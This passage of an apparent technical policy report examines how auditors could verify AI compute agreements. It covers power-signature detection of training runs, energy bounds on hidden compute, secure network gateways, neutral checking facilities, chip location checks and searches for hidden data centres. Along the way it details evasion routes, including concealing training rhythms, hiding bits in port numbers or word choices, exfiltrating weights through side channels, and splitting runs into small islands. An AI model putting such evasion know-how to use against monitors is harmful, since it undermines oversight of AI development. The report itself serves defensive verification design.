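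Tracking the rhythm matters because it drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested cable slows the whole run. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The tracking method, which engineers first developed for sonar, found at least 96% at every level of drift the researchers tried.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. The instruments already in data centres may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips, where the power supplies average their readings over a full second and the software records one every few seconds. The readings are also consistently too high, so an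 auditor would have to bring their own meter.

The researchers tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings, and the detector still found at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. They then simulated a full day of the two most effective kinds:

| | Concealment A | Concealment B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows in which training escaped detection | 55% | 73% |
| Runs detected within an hour | 68% | 44% |
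| Runs detected within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs detected within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to reach the same result | 267% | 93% |

A run that goes undetected in most windows can still trigger an alarm over a day, because the detector combines weak evidence across windows. For each window, the detector finds the share p of simulated permitted windows that score at least as high. It then multiplies a running total by 1 / (2√p) and raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. An unremarkable window lowers the total, while one in the top 1% multiplies it by at least five, so five of those in a row are enough to raise an alarm. When only permitted work is running, the factor averages one, which keeps the chance of ever reaching 1,000 below 0.1%.

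Under concealment B, 25 of the 200 simulated runs would probably have stayed hidden however long the auditor watched, because their windows looked too much like permitted ones. But a developer that needs 93% more compute must find almost twice as many chip-hours, which must also be missing from the auditor's accounts. The researchers measured these overheads on a model with only 30 million weights, so they could be quite different for a frontier model.

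Nobody has compared the simulation's model of inference with measurements from a real site. Its training runs cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The swing that Dominion recorded was slower, at 0.4 times a second, but still within the range that the detector searches. If some large runs update their weights only every four or five seconds, they would fall outside that range. An auditor could search for slower rhythms but would have to cut the readings into longer pieces.

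Ordinary grid engineering may be a bigger obstacle, because utilities want to eliminate the swings. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert in May after seeing significant oscillations from computing sites, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts in a frequency band that includes the whole range the detector searches. Such a limit would weaken the signal but might not remove it. Meta tested a way of evening out the power draw at its site that eliminated the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%.

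An honest developer may therefore erase the evidence just by smoothing its power draw to suit its utility. If batteries do the smoothing, the auditor can place the meter between them and the chips, or put a second meter on the batteries, which charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither option helps when the chips themselves draw power evenly. Regulators could at least require operators to declare any smoothing, so that auditors know when a flat reading is not evidence of compliance.

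### What a false-alarm rate means over a year

The table applies the false-alarm rates from these studies to a full year, or 8,760 hours, of permitted work.

| Monitor | False alarms in the tests | Expected in a year | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson's, on one idle chip | 1 in 8.35 hours | 1,050 | 5,300 |
| Kimpson's, on one chip generating text | 0 in 28.5 minutes | Unknown | 55,000 |
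| Site meter, each five-minute window judged alone | 1% of windows | 1,050 | Not given |
| Site meter, evidence combined over each day | 3 in 2,000 simulated days | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The chip monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The test included less than half an hour of text generation, which would be the main work of a busy inference site. The monitor raised no alarms during text generation, but a result from such a short period is consistent with almost any alarm rate an auditor would care about. At the rate measured on the idle chip, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 12,000 alarms an hour.

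The site meter is only workable if the evidence is combined. If each of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers had a meter, judging every window alone would produce about 104,000 false alarms a year. The daily test would produce about 54, or roughly one a week, which a small team could investigate. But this estimate depends on the simulation, and some permitted work also has a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* mentions servers that only read prompts, large batches of automated tests, and the chips' own power controls. A site with one of these could set off the alarm every day until the auditor learned to recognise it.

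Auditors could reduce chip alarms by monitoring only a sample of the chips. As with random checks of records, 305 sensors would give a 99% chance of catching a run that used 1.5% of a site's chips. The operator must not know which chips are monitored, so every server might need an identical sealed box, with a working sensor in only a few. Even then, the idle rate would give about 880 false alarms a day. To reduce that to one a day, each sensor could raise a false alarm only about once in ten months.

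Checking whether a monitor is that reliable would not be expensive. If 100 chips did permitted work for nine days without an alarm, the auditor could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was low enough. A sensible next experiment would run this test with the changing mix of models and requests that a real service handles.

Another way to filter out false alarms is to wait until several chips trigger alarms together. A large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, whereas chance errors on separate chips should rarely coincide. The filter would fail when the errors have a common cause, such as an update to the software that serves requests. Operators update this software often, and each update might require new reference recordings.

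Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself. The auditor might first ask for the job log covering the minutes that triggered the alarm, then rerun part of the declared work, and visit the site only if these steps don't explain the alarm.

### Why energy does not fix the amount of work

Since every operation uses energy, an auditor might hope to read the amount of computation from the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how well this would work. They first published the results in October and revised them in November. Their measure is

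hidden-work bound = (most hidden operations that the readings can't rule out) / (most declared-type operations the machine could do in that time).

A bound of 0.1 means that the operator could hide work that uses up to a tenth of the machine's capacity, and a bound of 1 means that the hidden work could use all of it.

The total energy has three parts:

total = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overhead.

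The meter measures total energy, and the researchers assume that another check has confirmed the declared operations. The auditor doesn't know the energy per operation. On an A100, the researchers measured values from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Number format has the largest effect, a factor of 13.5, because multiplying long numbers uses more circuitry than multiplying short ones. The values being multiplied account for a factor of almost two, since a transistor uses energy when it switches and some values cause more switching. The distance the data travels had little effect in these tests. Voltage, which the researchers couldn't vary, probably adds a factor of about 1.5.

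The same amount of energy can therefore power one operation or two dozen. Even if the auditor knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The auditor has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced, so if the declared work used less than the highest acceptable total, the difference could power undeclared work.

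Hidden work also has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free. The bound is therefore the smaller of two limits, one for energy and one for capacity:

energy limit = h × (r₂ − r₁) / r₀ + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

where

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses;
- r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation;
- r₀ is the lowest energy per hidden operation;
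- b is the allowance for uncertain overhead, such as idle power;
- g is how much faster the machine can do hidden operations than declared ones.

More declared work can hide more undeclared work from the power meter but leaves less capacity to run it, so the worst case lies in between. With the measured values, the worst case occurs when declared work fills 42% of the machine. The energy limit (0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26) and the capacity limit (0.58 × 2) are then both 1.16. This can exceed one because the chip handles some number formats twice as fast as the declared one.

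This worst case assumes that every unknown quantity favours the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The true figure for an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be far too high for an auditor who relied on power meters alone.

Further knowledge or assumptions bring the bound down. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

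| What the auditor knows or assumes | Bound |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a chip already at work | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work gives the largest absolute improvement, but it depends on knowing how fast the operator's chips ran, because speed affects voltage and voltage affects the energy per operation. No method of checking the speed is ready for use, and without one the bound stays at about 1. The next step requires an assumption about hidden work, which the auditor can't see. The assumption is reasonable if the hidden work is training a language model, but two examples don't establish a minimum for all useful computation. A more modest assumption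 is that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, as frontier training usually does. This lowers the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66 and the second from 0.34 to 0.23.

Even 0.059 is a lot of computing at a large site. By Lee's estimate, 5.9% of the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site could complete about four GPT-4-sized runs in three months. That comparison extrapolates from the result, because Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s, relied on the chips' built-in energy counters and have no version of the formula for many chips together. An outside meter would also record losses in power conversion and cooling, widening the bound.

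### The kind of work and the amount

Kimpson, Baker and Graham thus found that a power meter detects at least 96% of unconcealed large training runs and that it can leave a whole machine's worth of computing unexplained. These results are compatible because the detector uses the timing of the power readings, while the bound uses only their total. Similarly, a second-by-second record of a household's electricity use can show that the washing machine is running, but the monthly bill can't show how much laundry was in it.

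Which result matters more depends on the rule. If a company declares that a site does only inference, any large training run there is a violation, so the auditor only has to recognise training and doesn't need to measure the run's size. Power meters are well suited to this, provided nothing has smoothed out the power signal.

A developer's main training site is much harder to check. Training is permitted there, so detecting its rhythm in the power draw is not evidence of a violation. The auditor needs to know whether a run has passed a compute threshold or is masking a second run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* acknowledges that the detector would also respond to permitted fine-tuning and small runs, and that judging their size would require the energy measurements that the companion paper found weak.

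Counting chips may be a better way to estimate a run's size than measuring energy. Power use rises and falls together across chips in the same run, so meters on each rack might show which racks are working together and for how long. Multiplying those chip-hours by the chips' top speed would give an upper limit on the run's compute, regardless of how much energy each operation used. None of the four studies tried this, and measurements from a real cluster would be needed to test whether two runs side by side are distinct enough to tell apart.

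## Network taps and neutral checking facilities

Power readings can help an auditor recognise training, but they don't show which data or weights the chips are using. That information travels through network cables, and a network tap can copy it without interrupting the traffic. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep time-stamped records of trading. The Frankfurt exchange installed 60 devices for this purpose, according to MIRI. An AI developer is unlikely to let an auditor read its customers' messages or copy its models, so under the main proposals the auditor receives only hashes of the traffic. Any check of the original data happens in a secure facility that releases only the result.

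### Two places to tap

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south", and traffic between machines inside it "east-west". The table follows *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) and divides the east-west links into two kinds.

| Links | What they carry | What a tap could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre to outside world | Users' requests, answers, training scripts, staff commands | What the site was told to do and what it produced |
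| Chips to storage | Training data, weights, checkpoints | Which data a run read and which models it loaded or saved |
| Chip to chip | Gradients and other intermediate results | Whether chips were working together |

Taps between chips would provide the most direct evidence of a training run, because the chips exchange gradients at every update. Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical fibres inside a data centre would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre itself, compared with less than 0.01% for taps on its outside links. The inside links carry so much data that an auditor would probably record only random samples.

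Taps between racks miss traffic that stays within a rack, where many cables are copper. A simple glass device can split the light in a fibre, but copying a signal from copper requires electronics that Cankaya expects will take at least a year to develop before they can be manufactured. Missing the traffic within a rack matters less for large runs, because a single rack of 72 chips would need more than two years to repeat the largest model's pre-training at the speed assumed earlier for the K2 Team's chips.

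MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests the simpler idea of limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training needs much faster links than inference, so a suitable limit could block training while leaving inference usable. MIRI's experiments support this. Like a power meter, such a limit would suit a site declared as inference-only, but not a developer's main training site.

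### One request through the gateway

Cankaya and four colleagues released a design for the outside links in April 2026, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through a device they call the Secure Gateway Device. A user's request would go through these steps:

1. The request arrives in encrypted form. The operator's equipment decrypts it and passes it to the gateway.
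2. The gateway overwrites any technical details that the sender could have chosen freely, and releases the data on a fixed schedule.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends the hash along a separate fibre. The operator and the auditor each note when it arrives.
4. The chips process the request, and the answer leaves through the gateway in the same way.
5. The operator keeps the original request and answer, and a list showing which hashes belong to them.
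6. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching originals to a checking facility.
7. The facility hashes the originals to confirm that they are genuine. It then repeats the computation with the declared model and settings, and compares the results.

The second step prevents the operator from smuggling out the results of hidden work. For example, a computer picks a port number when it opens a connection, and it can send one secret bit by choosing between 5000 and 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, that comes to about 10 megabytes a day.

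The gateway replaces such choices with random numbers, but whoever supplied the numbers could hide messages in them. The operator and the auditor therefore generate them together. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. As long as one side chooses at random, the other can't control the result.

### How each side checks the device

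The auditor needs to know the operator hasn't altered the hashes, and the operator needs to know the auditor isn't using its equipment to steal data. A processor that both sides trusted would solve both problems, but nobody knows how to build one for rival governments. MIRI points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

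The gateway relies on optical splitters instead. The simplest kind consists of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues into two. It contains no chip or software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

The auditor supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends out. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records and would notice any extra data. The hashes then pass through a device that the operator controls, which sends them on at fixed times so that the auditor's processor can't hide information in their timing. Another splitter lets the auditor's processor confirm that the operator's device hasn't changed the hashes. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes this as trusting physics and basic cryptography instead of a shared chip.

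The auditor's processor could still leak one bit of information by deliberately sending a wrong hash, although the operator would notice the error. MIRI suggests that the two sides agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

Hashes conceal data only when there are too many possible inputs to try. If each hash covered a single token, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and identify each token by its matching hash. The designers recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over a longer stretch of traffic, such as 100 packets.

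### Storage, speed and cost

The paper estimates storage for a site with 100,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, answering requests at full capacity all year. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes. The yearly totals are

operator's originals = 200 million messages a second × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,260 petabytes

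auditor's hashes = 200 million messages a second × 32 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 200 petabytes.

Hard drives for the originals would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the data centre's cost by the paper's estimate. At the same price per drive, storing the hashes would cost another €3.6 million. These figures leave out servers, electricity and backup copies, but they also assume very wasteful storage. Putting more tokens in each message, compressing the data and computing fewer hashes could reduce the totals by orders of magnitude.

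A site that only trains models would need far less storage. At about four bytes a token, the 15.1 trillion tokens in the K2 Team's pre-training come to roughly 60 terabytes, which would fit on three of the drives in the estimate. Checkpoints that stay inside the site never cross the gateway, so they would not add to this total. But the hashes would show only what entered and left, so the auditor would still have to replay parts of the training to learn what happened inside.

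Computing the hashes fast enough should be possible. The example site sends out about 320 gigabits a second, and by the paper's calculation, one programmable chip costing around $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second. Cleaning the traffic is harder. Other researchers have built equipment that does it at 100 gigabits a second on a single link, so a large site would need several such devices. The paper's simulation, written in Python, managed 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow for the example site, though dedicated hardware would be much faster.

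Nobody has yet built and tested the complete gateway. The designers expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months, and that the engineers' time would cost more than the parts. Cankaya's cost estimate for the taps needs checking against a real site. According to MIRI, the estimate holds only if total traffic is at most about a hundred times the expected volume of requests and answers.

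### What could still leave unnoticed

The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, though it doesn't stop the work itself. The largest remaining loophole is the model's own answers. Because replays don't always match exactly, the checking facility has to accept small differences, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing between equally acceptable words. At a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would close the loophole. The gateway might also be able to drown out the hidden message by adding enough random noise to the choice of words.

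Fake breakdowns are a much smaller problem. An operator could cut off an answer after a chosen number of tokens and blame a hardware fault. Each fake fault would convey up to 13 bits. At the normal failure rate for 200,000 chips, about 96 a day, the operator could send roughly one kilobit a day, so sending a one-terabyte model would take millions of years.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a rival design that sets an upper limit on how much data could leak. The auditor records hashes of encrypted traffic and picks outputs at random. The operator must show how well a permitted computation predicts each one. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output can hold. When exact replay isn't available, this limit is more useful than a pass or fail result.

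Both designs are better at containing a trained model than a short answer. A prohibited run produces a very large file, but a hidden model could also be valuable for a single paragraph of its output, which would fit through a tiny leak.

### Inside a checking facility

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre controlled by a neutral country or an international institution. The operator and the auditor both inspect and monitor the building, and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The operator sends encrypted data, and the hashes prove that these are the data it used. Both sides can review the checking software, but the chips' protected mode hides the operator's weights from the auditor and the auditor's secret tests from the operator. The facility reports the result and deletes the data.

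Somebody with physical access to a server can defeat this protected mode (see Section 4), so the facility needs guards as well as secure chips. The host country could also seize the building. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory, and that several countries could host facilities so that none has too much influence.

MIRI would put the facility inside the operator's own site, so that secrets never leave it, even in encrypted form. The facility could be as small as three server racks, with no connection to other networks apart from closely controlled links. The operator, the auditor and a third party would each supply a set of computers that they trust. All three sets receive the same data, and a result leaves the facility only if their outputs match. If the work complies with the rules, the facility releases only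 the list of hashes it checked. If the work doesn't comply, the report could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

A missing original counts as a failed check. A replay that gives a different result leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a technical fault. If the three sets of computers produce different results, the facility releases nothing and the parties investigate.

Replay needs fast AI chips, which may have hidden flaws. In MIRI's design, a small, simple computer gives the fast chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't just repeat that answer. The simple computer then compares the chip's answer with the operator's.

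Guards and cameras would control access. Inspectors with different backgrounds would watch one another and sometimes remove splitters for laboratory tests. Security must be stricter here than in the rest of the data centre because the auditor's computers handle the operator's weights and customer data. MIRI warns that leaking even a few bits could matter.

On-site facilities avoid transporting secrets, but building one at each of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers would put a rival's computers beside a developer's most valuable data at 99 sites. Shared facilities would be fewer but more attractive to thieves. MIRI leaves the choice of location open. Harack and colleagues say that neutral facilities face security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and call the facilities' feasibility a major uncertainty for AI verification.

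Some rules may also need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could examine selected data inside the facility and send out a single bit for each judgement, indicating compliant or not. They mention flags visible from outside as one way to do this. The idea has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in controlled rooms. But assessors would remember what they saw, so they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or leading AI companies for several years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

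They also propose checking a new model before its developer can use it. The training hardware would encrypt the finished weights with two keys, one from the developer and one from the auditor, and the auditor would release its key only after the model passed. Unlike random inspections, this would stop a developer from benefiting from a prohibited model after the auditor discovers it. The scheme works only if the developer can't bypass the encryption, and it would delay honest developers whenever a check took longer than planned.

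### Secure devices attached to chips

Harack and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by James Petrie and others for a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, which would move much of the checking next to the AI chip. The chip and a secure processor would share an enclosure designed to resist tampering. The processor would apply rules that both sides had agreed on and could stop the chip from doing prohibited work. Because trust would rest on the enclosure and the secure processor, the AI chip could be an older model with no security features of its own.

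Large models run on many chips at once, so Harack and colleagues expect that one device for a whole group would be more efficient than one per chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that mechanisms built into hardware could show which chips are connected during a training run and let auditors test a model without obtaining its weights. A reliable list of connected chips would help auditors apply a compute threshold, since it would show how many chips a run could have used.

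If the enclosures were strong enough, operators could use FlexHEG in buildings with no outside monitoring. MIRI doubts that anyone will soon make them strong enough to stop a highly capable attacker, and assumes that guards or sensors will be necessary. FlexHEG also needs a secure processor that both sides trust, a requirement the optical splitters avoid. The gateway therefore looks more realistic in the next few years, at least for data centres that allow guards.

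### Objections and replies

Developers may train a model across several data centres, which then exchange huge amounts of data over unguarded cables. Cankaya expects new data centres to be large enough to make this unnecessary for pre-training. Harack and colleagues instead plan for training to be spread across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which is the safer assumption for an auditor. Cankaya's fallback is to monitor each site separately with its own taps and to sample the fibres between sites at random, without telling the operator which fibre comes next. If the taps at both ends compute hashes in the same way, the hashes of data leaving one site should also match those of data arriving at another.

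Critics of replay argue that exact repetition demands a lot of developers, because a single unpredictable component can make the results differ and any software update can introduce one. The designers reply that inference usually gives identical results under identical conditions. The operator would have to record the hardware, software and model, and how many requests the chips processed together. According to MIRI, the checking facility doesn't need the same chips, because software can imitate the order in which the original chips add numbers. Cankaya demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using a prototype that was not designed for speed.

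This evidence concerns inference. Cankaya accepts that training is a different problem and would start with inference, relying on tests of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This concession matters a lot to an auditor of training runs, because tests of finished models can't replace checks on the training itself.

Even with good replay software, some checks will fail when the operator is honest, and a cheating operator could blame its failures on technical faults too. MIRI wants both sides to measure the normal error rate before the system is put into use, and to agree on how to investigate each failure. It has not yet worked out such a procedure.

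The dependence on guarded buildings is harder to answer. The gateway is useful only if data has no other way out, but data can also escape by radio or through power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and possible defences. Drawing on it, MIRI's overview recommends power-line filters and radio jammers to keep hidden traffic below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to escape, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. Existing protection for rooms that hold state secrets is too slow to manufacture for whole data centres, so the defences would need new, cheaper equipment.

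Repairs would also take up inspectors' time. Harack and colleagues point out that opening a sealed group of chips creates a chance to tamper with it, so an inspector might have to watch the repair. At the failure rate used in the gateway paper, a site with 200,000 chips would have about four unexpected hardware failures an hour. Many may need only a restart, but a large site would probably still need inspectors day and night.

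## Finding data centres that were not declared

At best, gateways, taps and power meters can show that no prohibited run is taking place at the sites an auditor knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks, which are keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. They reviewed eight proposals and concluded that, as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips will probably be the first of these to fail. If the tracking of new chips worked, the search would also be the shortest task, because inspectors would need to do it only once, when the agreement began.

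### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An auditor could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. A factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build in secret at present.

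Records of chips already sold are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates, which attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners holds 3.4 million. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, but around a million might remain untraced. A million chips as fast as H100s could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the total.

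Sellers may also be wrong about who the buyer is. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A count of chips leaving the factory would have included those chips but listed the wrong owners.

Smuggling continued in 2026. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities and some through Southeast Asia. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the alleged illegal sale of 130 Nvidia B300 servers to Chinese customers. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), prosecutors called a senior manager at Nvidia the central figure. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed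 diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that US prosecutors unsealed an indictment on 8 December alleging that an executive acting for the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia servers to China.

CNAS (2025), another American think tank, suggested requiring companies to notify the government whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. That would fill gaps in the records, but a smuggler can file a false notice, so the auditor also needs a way to check where the chip is.

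### Checking a chip's location

The leading way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known location contacts the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. GPS is less suitable because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

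The check depends on the chip's secret key. Somebody who copied the key, as researchers did with Intel and AMD processors (see Section 4), could reply from an approved location while the chip sat in another country. A chip with no internet connection doesn't reply. Inspectors can ask about chips that don't reply, but a missing reply isn't proof of a violation, since chips fail and owners retire them.

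A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres also contains many buildings, so it is too large an area for an auditor who needs the address of a hidden data centre. An export regulator may need to know only that a chip is outside China.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, compared timed signals with other ways of tracking chips, including video inspections and having owners post chips in for examination. It favours timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET expects this to help investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the significant shortcomings of timed signals have had too little attention. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET describes the cost as feasible but not trivial.

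American law did not require such checks as of 8 December 2026. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent to, or transferred within, foreign countries. Either timed signals or "periodic" on-site audits would satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random, so an operator could move the chips before the auditors arrived. The act also wouldn't help find a hidden data centre in the United States, because it covers only chips that go abroad.

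The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The act is one of three chip bills that Congress considered adding to the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that would tighten China's access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on it within days (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

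Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor chips across several sites. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, so that the Commerce Department can audit the identity and location of their chips. This means Nvidia supplies the evidence about its own customers. CSET recommends that a certified outside party run any such system, to avoid conflicts of interest.

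### Satellite and heat images

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is the clearest sign of a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10-megawatt site, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, would fit in a 2,000-square-metre building but need cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building would be unusual.

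A one-megawatt data centre has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Infrared images can show that cooling equipment is hot, but not what is heating it. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the country's airspace.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. An intelligence agency might do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

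### Electricity accounts

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined whether records from the American power grid could reveal much smaller sites. In the November study, a developer splits a run among "islands", small groups of chips that each train a copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates. The smallest island has 16 H100s, the most that a draft treaty from MIRI would leave unregistered. Each chip and its share of the server use about one kilowatt, and cooling adds about 60%:

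16 chips × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW.

An island uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes, so it would stand out on a household meter. On a business meter, its overnight power use would reveal it. Parshall uses the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for an island.

About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. In a measured sample of buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only 6 of 796 had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, and in a national model almost none did. If those shares held for all 943,000, inspectors would have between 14 and 7,100 buildings to visit. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts, as part of a search for cannabis growers.

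The smallest hidden load in the study, 26 kilowatts, is detectable if the island has its own meter, but much harder to detect further up the grid. Parshall added the power use of real training jobs to recordings from the Caltech campus, with the island's load spread evenly over the three wires of the supply. At a building's main supply, a detector flagged at least 98% of the times an island switched on. On a line carrying about a megawatt, it flagged at most 24%, and at the supply to the whole campus it did no better than chance. The campus supply is slightly smaller than a typical neighbourhood line at one Oregon utility, so auditors would need readings from customers' meters or from nearby transformers.

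A separate detector looked for the rhythm of training, with a target of one false alarm per line per day. At that rate, the country's 200,000 or so neighbourhood lines would produce about six million false alarms a month.

### Islands hidden behind a larger customer

A developer could instead put an island behind the meter of a factory or hospital. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice it in the electricity records if the host's average load were at least five times the island's. Grid data then can't find the island, but they can show which sites are large enough to hide one. About 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips. If N sites could hide an island, S of them do, and inspectors visit k at random, then

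detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − k / N)^S.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 131 islands of 16 chips. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would need about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The American workplace safety regulator makes about 30,000 visits a year. The table gives the yearly visits for other cases, with the number of islands in brackets.

| Size of run | 16-chip islands | 128-chip islands | 2,048-chip islands |
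|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they need more islands, and finding any one of them exposes the run. Larger islands are also easier to find, since few sites can hide them.

These figures assume that inspectors know the size of the islands and always recognise one. If they don't know the size, a 10²⁶ run takes 6,748 visits a year. If they recognise an island only half the time, the number of visits for 16-chip islands doubles. It roughly doubles again if the auditor screens sites with a simple test of monthly electricity use, which in Parshall's trial missed about a fifth of the islands that should have been noticeable. Together, missed recognition and this screening raise the 2,649 visits to about 10,000.

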